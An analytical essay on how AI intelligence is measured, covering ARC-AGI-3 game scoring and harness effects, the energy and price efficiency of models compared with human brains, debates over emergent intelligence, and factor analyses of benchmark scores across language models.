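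Reasoning models raised scores on ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have the same format but need more steps. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about five minutes on one from the second. The o3 versions that OpenAI later made available solved 41% and 53% of the first set, depending on how much they reasoned, but no more than 3% of the second, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, the best models solved 98.5% of the first set and 95.8% of the second.

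The foundation suspects that developers made some of this progress in the way Chollet had described, by training models heavily on similar puzzles. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its solutions and train on the ones that worked, millions of times over. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. The test uses that colour code, but models receive the puzzles as tables of numbers, and the testers had not told Gemini which number stood for which colour.

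### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a shape turns, and discover several moves later that the shape has to line up with an outline in the corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

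The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested for novelty, counting two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately use different rules. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 of these, which it calls the semi-private set.

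To measure human performance, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another. Overall, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

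### Scoring by the number of moves

A brute-force program could win many of these games by trying everything, so completing a level is not enough for full marks. The score depends on how many actions the player took compared with people:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is the square of that, 1%. An AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

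When the first scores appeared, critics on social media objected that the human baseline wasn't typical, because it was then the second-best performance among about ten people. They also thought that squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves made models look worse than they were. A model that finished every level in twice as many moves as a person would score 25%, which a reader could easily mistake for failing three levels in four. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for a model that takes twice as many moves.

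In April it changed two rules. It made the human figure the median among people who finished the level, partly because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible. It also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. It kept the squaring. Scores rose by about half a percentage point.

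The scores are easy to misread, as critics said, but the scoring method does not explain why models did so badly in the spring. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that finished every level at that slowest permitted pace would still score 4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, so it must have failed to finish most of the levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects into matching shapes, but it kept clicking on targets until the run ended. The test is meant to distinguish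 learning a game from completing a level without learning it, as Opus 4.7 did here.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
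| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists a single figure for each model. It gives GPT-6 99.95%, close to the 99.9% Astra scored with the provider's harness, so the November figures are probably comparable with that score and not with the 62.7%. Cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which solves 57.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, scored 0.4%.

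A harness is the software around a model, such as the loop that turns a language model into an agent. It determines which tools the model can use and what information the model keeps from one request to the next. Memory matters in these games because the model receives a new request at every turn. With the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The provider's harness uses features that OpenAI offers to all its customers. It keeps the model's reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it grows too long.

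ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much difference this makes. With the standard harness, Astra needed its "max" reasoning setting to reach 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

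TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is more informative for a comparison with people, because the people in San Francisco could also remember their thoughts from a moment earlier.

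The type of harness matters too. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The foundation had already seen a harness that researchers built with three of the public games in mind take Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but leave it at 0% on a different one. In terms of Chollet's formula, people had supplied priors that suited some games and not others. OpenAI's harness contains no strategies for the games, so Astra worked out the rules itself.

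### Fewer moves, at a higher price

Astra also learned the games quickly. In its "max" run with OpenAI's harness, which scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. In the spring, its paper had described highly efficient adaptation by machines, at least the kind that leads to major innovation, as "well outside our reach".

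Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It used its own algebraic shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The notes look like a small model of the game, which Astra could use to predict the effect of a move before making it. Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast learning to come from world models of roughly this kind, but they doubt that predicting tokens is the way to get them. Astra's play is evidence that it can work, at least in simple games. The games don't test LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world, because objects in them don't slip, spill or break.

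Moves are only one of the resources a learner uses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and its best run with the standard harness cost about $475 a game. People were paid roughly $12.78 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. If they finished the semi-private games as often as the public ones, a completed game would cost about $35 in fees, about a tenth of Astra's $342. ARC Prize notes that the fee mostly pays for a person's time, and that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra therefore learned from less experience than people but used far more resources.

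### Does training count as experience?

Counting moves within a game leaves out everything the player learned beforehand. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text and a great many problems before it saw its first level. Chollet's formula counts what that training contributed as priors if measurement starts when the game does, or as experience if measurement starts with the untrained network. Either way, it increases the denominator and lowers the score.

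The formula counts only information that helps with the task, which weakens the objection. Most of what Astra has read, such as text about tax law or the French Revolution, doesn't help it find out what a purple square does. Human results also aren't adjusted for prior experience, although an adult has spent decades handling objects and may have played hundreds of video games.

It would be much stronger if Astra had trained on large numbers of similar games, because Astra would then have had a good part of the solution before it started, like the pre-loaded system in the card game. OpenAI could have generated such games, as the foundation suspects developers did with the older puzzles. The public games had been available since March, and by the spring people and programs had played ARC-AGI-3 games over a million times. Some scores fit this suspicion. In October, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview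 solved 61.8% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 0.17% on the games, as one would expect if its developers had trained it for the older test and not the newer one. But the games also require exploration, which the puzzles do not, and that could explain the gap just as well.

Practising on imitations of the public games would help only to a limited extent, because most of the rules in the semi-private games do not appear in the public ones. The foundation also excludes from its official leaderboard any system built specially for the games. But it cannot inspect a company's training data, so it cannot say how much of Astra's speed came from general ability and how much from familiarity with this sort of game.

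Even if the less flattering explanation is correct, Astra had never seen these particular games, and it worked out their rules in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. Anyone deciding whether to give a trained system an unfamiliar job will care mainly about that result. Its training history matters more to someone who wants to know whether its way of learning is as good as a child's.

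### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met that standard of efficiency for one family of skills, at least when efficiency is measured in moves. The games are small, their rules never change, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each has a definite way to win. Someone starting a new job often has none of these advantages. ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reports that Mike Knoop, another of the foundation's founders, said the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

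When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its definition of AGI has always covered any human skill. A sceptic might still suspect it of changing its standard, since it is already working out what its next test should measure. A finite series of games can never show that a system meets such a broad definition, so the foundation will at some point have to say how many kinds of skill would be enough.

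The games also don't test whether a system retains what it has learned, which matters a good deal in human learning. Astra starts each game afresh and stores what it works out in its notes and retained reasoning, without any change to the network. Researchers could test retention by teaching a model a previously unpublished kind of game, taking away its notes, and checking a week later whether it still knew how to play.

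## Efficiency in resources and in ideas

Counting moves measures how much experience a learner needs. People also call a system efficient if it uses little data, energy or money, and they call a way of thinking efficient if it explains a great deal with few ideas. These last two kinds of efficiency don't always go together. A pocket calculator uses almost no power but has no ideas, while a physicist may spend years and a large grant finding one idea that explains half a dozen phenomena.

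### Words heard and words read

Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is at least 130,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of 12. Most leading developers no longer publish how much text they use to train their newest models.

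The child and the language model did not learn the same things, however. A 12-year-old can't answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in eight languages. The child also learned from more than words. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, since each moment looks much like the last, but nobody has a good way of deciding how much to discount it.

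Evolution complicates the comparison further, because a child starts with a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes, including the instructions for the rest of the body. A model with a trillion parameters takes up more than 2,000 times as much space. The genome is too small to pass on a large store of knowledge, though evolution may have given children very good ways of learning. The child is still far more efficient than the model if only the genome counts as inheritance, but may not be if all the lives and deaths that selected the genome count too.

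The comparison with children leaves out one advantage of machines, which is that a trained model can be copied. Every copy begins with everything the training run produced, while each child has to start again. If half a million people use Llama, its training text comes to fewer words per user than a child hears by age 12. Dividing the text among users is a reasonable way to account for the resources used, but it has no bearing on how well the system learns.

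### A brain's power and a model's

*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects three estimates of the energy a chatbot uses for a typical answer: 0.24 watt-hours from Google, 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 0.3 from Epoch AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.3 watt-hours in just under a minute. If a person spends ten minutes writing a reply, their brain uses about ten times as much energy as the chatbot does.

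Agents use far more energy than chatbots because they call the model repeatedly. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, describes research at the Korean institute KAIST in which some agent requests used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot's answer. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that the programming agent Claude Code used up to 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Дорошенко in *ШІ працює вхолосту?*. The table shows how long a brain could run on these amounts of energy, assuming that a chatbot's answer uses 0.3 watt-hours.

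| Activity | Energy | Running time of one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chatbot answer | 0.3 Wh | 54 seconds |
| Most demanding agent requests | about 41 Wh | 2 hours |
| Programming agent, up to one day | 5.9 kWh | 12 days |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model | about 21.6 million kWh | 123,000 years |

The last row is calculated from Meta's report that training took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. The same energy would power about 6,000 human brains from birth to age 20. If copies of the model did the work of more than 6,000 people, training would use less energy per worker than a brain uses by that age. Spread over 100 billion answers, the training energy would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each.

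The table leaves out energy on both sides. A brain needs a body, the rest of which uses several times as much energy as the brain does, and the person usually needs a heated room and years of school. The training figure excludes cooling, failed experiments and chip manufacturing. The comparison also depends on how much work each does. Twelve brain-days of electricity is a lot if the agent does what one person could program in a day, but not if it does two weeks' worth of that person's work.

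### What a watt or a dollar buys

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the efficiency of models that can run on a personal computer by dividing the share of questions a model answered successfully by the average power its chip drew. For open-ended chat, an answer was successful if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's. The best combination of model and chip succeeded on 23.2% of questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, while the power implied by their figures fell from about 293 watts to 171. The ratio therefore rose 5.3-fold, the product of a roughly threefold gain from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from better chips.

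A watt measures the rate at which a chip uses energy, and a joule is the energy used at one watt for one second. Newer chips also finish sooner, so success per joule rose about 18-fold, more than success per watt did. Success per watt matters to someone designing a laptop that mustn't overheat, and success per joule matters to someone paying the electricity bill.

"Intelligence per watt" is a misleading name for either measure. A device that always chose the first of ten options would be right about 10% of the time and could run on a thousandth of a watt. It would score 100 on this measure, while the best real system of 2025 scored 0.004. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the success rates alongside the ratios, which can't be interpreted safely without them.

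Price estimates avoid this trap by fixing the level of success and tracking how much it costs to reach. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That was much faster than the average decline they found, which was 13-fold a year.

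Other researchers found slower price declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a token falls by 71% a year at constant capability, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates about 40%.

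| Estimate | What the researchers priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token, at listed prices across the whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | A token, weighted by how much people use each model | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, on the models offering the best value | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
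| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question, by the cheapest route to a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

Much of the spread comes from pricing different things. The lowest price of reaching a given score falls faster than prices across the market as a whole, and a price per token misses any reduction in the number of tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example in which the same FrontierMath score took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price of a completed task but could not establish one. However, his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so his data could not have shown savings from models using fewer tokens over time.

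Zhu's audit of the benchmarks found signs that test questions from six of them might have leaked into training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated price decline much slower under two of his three statistical methods. This is a reason for caution about all four estimates, because benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still give a poor idea of how much better one model is than another.

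Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as competition or a company's willingness to lose money. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude these by studying models that anyone can download and run, which leave little room for a markup, and then adjusting for cheaper chips. They attributed a threefold improvement a year to the models themselves and the methods for running them. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

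### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues call language models extremely inefficient in their use of energy, but their main argument is about economy of ideas. It starts from what scientists mean by emergence. Something has emerged, in this sense, when a system organises itself so that a description much shorter than one of all its parts still predicts what it will do. For example, people can predict what a river will do from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without following each water molecule.

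Krakauer and colleagues call an ability an *emergent capability* only if the network has formed a new, compact internal representation that accounts for its success. AI researchers used to cite the jump in scores on three-digit addition, from 8% for a model with 13 billion parameters to 80% for one with 175 billion. A sudden jump in a benchmark score is not enough to show that a new representation has formed, because that requires looking inside the network.

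*Emergent intelligence* also requires the system to use such compact representations to solve a broad range of problems, carrying an idea from one problem to another by analogy, with little modification. The inverse square law is their example. At twice the distance from a lamp, light is a quarter as strong because it has spread over a sphere with four times the area. Sound from a small source, gravity and the force between electric charges all weaken with distance in the same way. A student who has understood the law for light needs only a small adjustment to use it for sound.

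A calculator can't make that adjustment. Engineers gave it several very efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot connect two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Adding more functions would make it more capable but not intelligent. Mathematicians, by contrast, are often poor at arithmetic but can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", whereas a system that needs another special method for each new kind of problem does "more with more".

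Krakauer and colleagues also point to how people pass ideas on. In an experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned arbitrary pairings of symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could work out the context by trial and error, and their brain activity became organised in a similar way. When experimenters explained the task in words, people's brain activity became organised the same way within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated anything similar in a language model.

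They present rather little direct evidence about models. Their most promising example is OthelloGPT, a small network that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they consider the evidence that the representation guided the network's predictions weak. They cite abilities that failed when conditions changed, but also an experiment in which language models predicted how physical systems would behave over time without extra training. They conclude that emergent intelligence remains unproven in language models.

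They go further and find "little reason" to expect it, because training a network with an enormous number of parameters to score well on benchmarks puts no obvious pressure on it to find compact ideas. But a large network can hold a compact idea, as the brain does with some 100 trillion connections. They also quote Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. A neuron-by-neuron account of a student applying the inverse square law would be massively complex too. By their own definition, the question is whether a shorter description exists at a higher level, which the size of the detailed description doesn't settle. In the experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude, researchers found one such reusable step, on a very small scale.

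### Do people meet this standard?

In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail the test. He begins with an experiment that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants first read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along several mined roads that are safe only for small forces. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

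When the story appeared in a memory task and nobody mentioned that it might help, 3 of 15 participants (20%) found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another experiment without a hint, 35% to 43% succeeded. When the experimenters told participants to use the story, everybody solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. A hint helped less in a later study by Laura Novick and Holyoak, where students had to transfer a method from a problem about planting a garden to one about arranging a marching band. Only 50% to 68% succeeded even when told which numbers corresponded.

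Kilov also points out that experts' skills transfer poorly. Neurologists are bad at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board if the pieces are placed randomly. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. Kilov concludes that experts mostly do "more with more", accumulating so many patterns that little in their field is new to them. If we call that intelligent in people, he argues, we should say the same of an "archipelago" of specialised AI systems with no unifying principles.

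He accepts that some transfer is genuine, including that of the inverse square law, but suggests that a series of such successes may be luck. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 200, which strengthens his point. But the example does not show that scientific discovery is much like tossing coins, and a discovered law keeps working for everyone who learns it, whether or not its discoverer was lucky.

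The reply succeeds against one version of the standard, under which a thought is intelligent only if it applies a compact idea to a new field. By that standard, very few human thoughts are intelligent, and even the best work of a surgeon or a bridge champion does not qualify. Usually relying on familiar patterns is therefore not enough alone to show that a model lacks intelligence.

This argument is less successful against the version Krakauer and colleagues hold, which concerns what a system is able to do. A system can have an ability it rarely uses, just as people who run marathons spend most of their time sitting or walking. Gick and Holyoak's results give Krakauer and colleagues some support, because most people could use the analogy after a few words about the story. They just weren't in the habit of looking for it. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different experiments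 and 15 people is a small group, but the hint seems to have made a very large difference. Such a hint is the kind of quick instruction that Krakauer and colleagues regard as typical of human intelligence.

The studies of experts are also limited because they mostly test how well people perform when they first enter a new area, not how quickly they learn it. A neurologist who retrains in cardiology may start badly but still learn much faster than someone with no medical education, because ideas about blood flow, drugs and evidence carry over. Researchers would have to follow both through the training to find out whether this happens.

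The part of Kilov's argument that still holds is that people and models should be judged by the same standard. Krakauer and colleagues judge people by their best moments and models by how they are typically built. If a person's best moments count, so should a model's, and by late 2026 these include a new kind of code for the Unique Games Conjecture and proofs that combine ideas from separate papers. It is still unknown whether the models found these through a compact idea or through a great many small patterns.

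### The same proofs at a thousand times the cost

Suppose two systems produce identical proofs of the same hundred theorems, but one spends $10 per proof and the other $10,000. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them equal scores because it counts only success, and Chollet's has no term for money or energy either. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence partly by "a minimal expenditure of energy", so by their definition the cheaper system should be more intelligent if it also uses less energy.

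The answer ought to depend on why one system costs more than the other. The difference might come from electricity and hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip running the same model achieved 11 to 20 times as much success per joule when it handled 64 requests together as when it handled one at a time. Older chips and a generous profit margin could account for much of the remaining difference. The two systems might then be the same program, and it would be very odd to call that program more intelligent when it handles more requests at once. Similarly, in Roodman and Bye's example, nobody would call Luna 725 times as intelligent as the earlier model because it reached the same score at 1/725 of the cost.

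The extra money could also pay for search. Suppose again that a proof requires 100 choices among ten moves each, and that the cheap system identifies the right move every time. The expensive one identifies it 97 times and has to guess at the other three, trying up to 1,000 combinations until the proof checker accepts one. Its higher cost does reflect worse judgement, but exaggerates the difference, because it also identified the right move at 97 of the 100 points.

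Any real system has limited resources, so it can solve hard problems only if it avoids most of the useless attempts. In practice, then, intelligence requires some efficiency. Beyond that point, efficiency is mainly a separate merit, like a car's fuel economy, though it can also improve performance. With $10,000 to spend on a harder theorem, a system that costs $10 per attempt can make a thousand attempts, while one that costs $10,000 per attempt can make only one. A slow system may also fail outright if it has to act before a deadline.

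A calculator does arithmetic on far less power than a mathematician, but Krakauer and colleagues say it is not intelligent. Their own example therefore counts against including energy efficiency in the definition of intelligence. The calculator lacks a set of ideas that it can adapt and reuse. Having such ideas is a better candidate for inclusion, because it affects which problems a system can solve next. It overlaps with reasoning and learning, but it differs from sound reasoning, since a long proof can be sound without containing any idea that is useful for other problems.

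A series of related theorems might reveal whether either system has such ideas, which a hundred identical proofs cannot do. Researchers could let each system keep its earlier proofs, record how much computation it uses on each new theorem, and compare that with the amount used by a fresh copy that has seen none of those proofs. If the first proof contained an idea that carries over, the system that remembers it should need much less computation for the later theorems. A system that does "more with more" would need nearly as much as the fresh copy each time.

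## Whether the facets rise and fall together

If the systems that score best on tests also reason best and learn fastest, calling one system more intelligent than another is vague but not misleading. If these facets don't rise and fall together, someone who hears that a system is more intelligent may expect sound reasoning or answers that take little computation, and get neither. Psychologists faced a similar question about people, and researchers have since applied the psychologists' statistical methods to language models.

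### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. The following scores for five students are invented.

| Student | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
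| Ana | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Cem | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Dora | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Eli | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they show no such pattern. Here vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.7, and puzzles correlate at 0.6 with each of them. One factor can reproduce these correlations if it correlates at about 0.84 with vocabulary, 0.84 with arithmetic and 0.72 with puzzles, because multiplying the numbers for any two tests gives the correlation between them. Squaring each number gives the share of that test's variance, or spread in scores, that the factor accounts for, and the average share is 64%. A single factor will nearly always fit three tests, so real studies use more tests.

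The calculation does not show that a single ability contributes to all three tests. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that overlapping skills could produce the same pattern. Suppose each test draws on ten small, unrelated skills and shares a different five with each of the other two tests. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.5, and the analysis will produce a general factor, although no skill contributes to all three. Abilities may also strengthen one another, as when a student who reads well learns arithmetic faster from a book.

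### One factor or several in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac applied this kind of analysis to 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. They started with 3,862 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and removed those that were too similar. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, correlations between mental tests average 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

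By this measure, language models are more uniform in their abilities than people are, but the comparison is not quite fair. Models do not get tired or anxious, and some of the tests had thousands of questions, so chance affected their scores less. Nine of the 12 tests came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Such a narrow set of tests raises the correlations, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

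Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. "General" here describes the pattern of correlations, not a high level of ability, so a group of very weak models could also show a general factor.

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-3 and other early models and concluded that their abilities were "not monolithic". *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of tasks, including summaries and dialogue. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the scores that Artificial Analysis was publishing in July 2026.

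| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general factor with 66%, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Not given | Eight |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five, the largest with 72% of the variance they jointly explain |
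| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | One |

Zhu's 96 model configurations include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Removing the duplicates leaves 89 models and makes the factor even more dominant.

The number of factors depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, which rules out finding that all eight depend partly on a general one. They chose eight partly so that the factors would explain 85% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. A general factor could explain these correlations. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models.

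Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This finding is still hard to reconcile with a single dimension of intelligence. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the same training can improve one ability while damaging another.

Zhu also looked for further dimensions by hiding each of four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, one at a time, and predicting its scores from the remaining 11. A single average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Three factors did better only with the type of prediction method that worked best, and did worse with another. So a single number contains most of the information in a table of benchmark scores, but probably leaves out a little.

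Some of the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain follows a recognisable pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names this second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be strong at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale and found that a model's position predicted its benchmark scores well, but they do not think a single number can fully describe what a model can do.

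### Size, date and other common causes

Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary, because older children are taller and know more words. This correlation doesn't show that one ability underlies both. Language models also differ in something like age, since newer ones have usually been trained with more computation, better data and better methods.

Kearns tested how much of the correlation came from size. He estimated how well a model with a given number of parameters should do on each test, subtracted that from its actual score, and correlated the differences. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates accounted for about half of the variation in his main factor. When he extracted three factors, adjusting for release date reduced the main factor's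 share of the variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. He had so few models, however, that the true reduction could be zero.

Kearns calls the general factor "illusory" and concludes that it is best explained as a stand-in for size. His results don't support so strong a conclusion. The correlation of 0.48 that remained after he adjusted for size is about what psychologists find in people. His dominant factor split into three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%, when he included size in the analysis and put the scores on a different mathematical scale. But when he changed the scale and left size out, the figures were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to explain most of the split.

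No scale is obviously the right one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. Going from 95% to 99% may matter more than going from 50% to 54%. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which can't be made from the scores alone.

Size may also be a real cause of general ability. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on their general factor, with a correlation of 0.54, and compared this to the link between neuron density and cognitive ability in animals. If enlarging a network makes it better at law, algebra and history together, we can reasonably say that its general ability has grown.

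Scores could also rise together because each subject improved separately, which would be a greater problem for that reading. If a school hires better teachers in every department, its results will rise in every subject, even if learning chemistry does nothing for anyone's French. AI developers likewise collect training material for programming, mathematics and many other subjects at the same time. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a shared ability using only the scores of finished models, and Kearns accepts that his data support no causal claims. An experiment could better separate the two explanations by giving one of two identical models extra training in mathematics alone and then testing both on law.

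### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged profile if it excels at hard tasks but fails at some that people find easy. The metaphor became popular in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". In their experiment with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 improved work on many tasks but made the consultants less likely to reach the right answer on one that seemed about as difficult. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve complex mathematical problems yet rank 9.11 above 9.9. Models of that time also famously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", a task made harder because they receive text as tokens, not letters.

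The best models have largely stopped making such mistakes, as their results on Kelly and colleagues' easy prompts show. No leading model could play the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, but the games were nearly solved by autumn.

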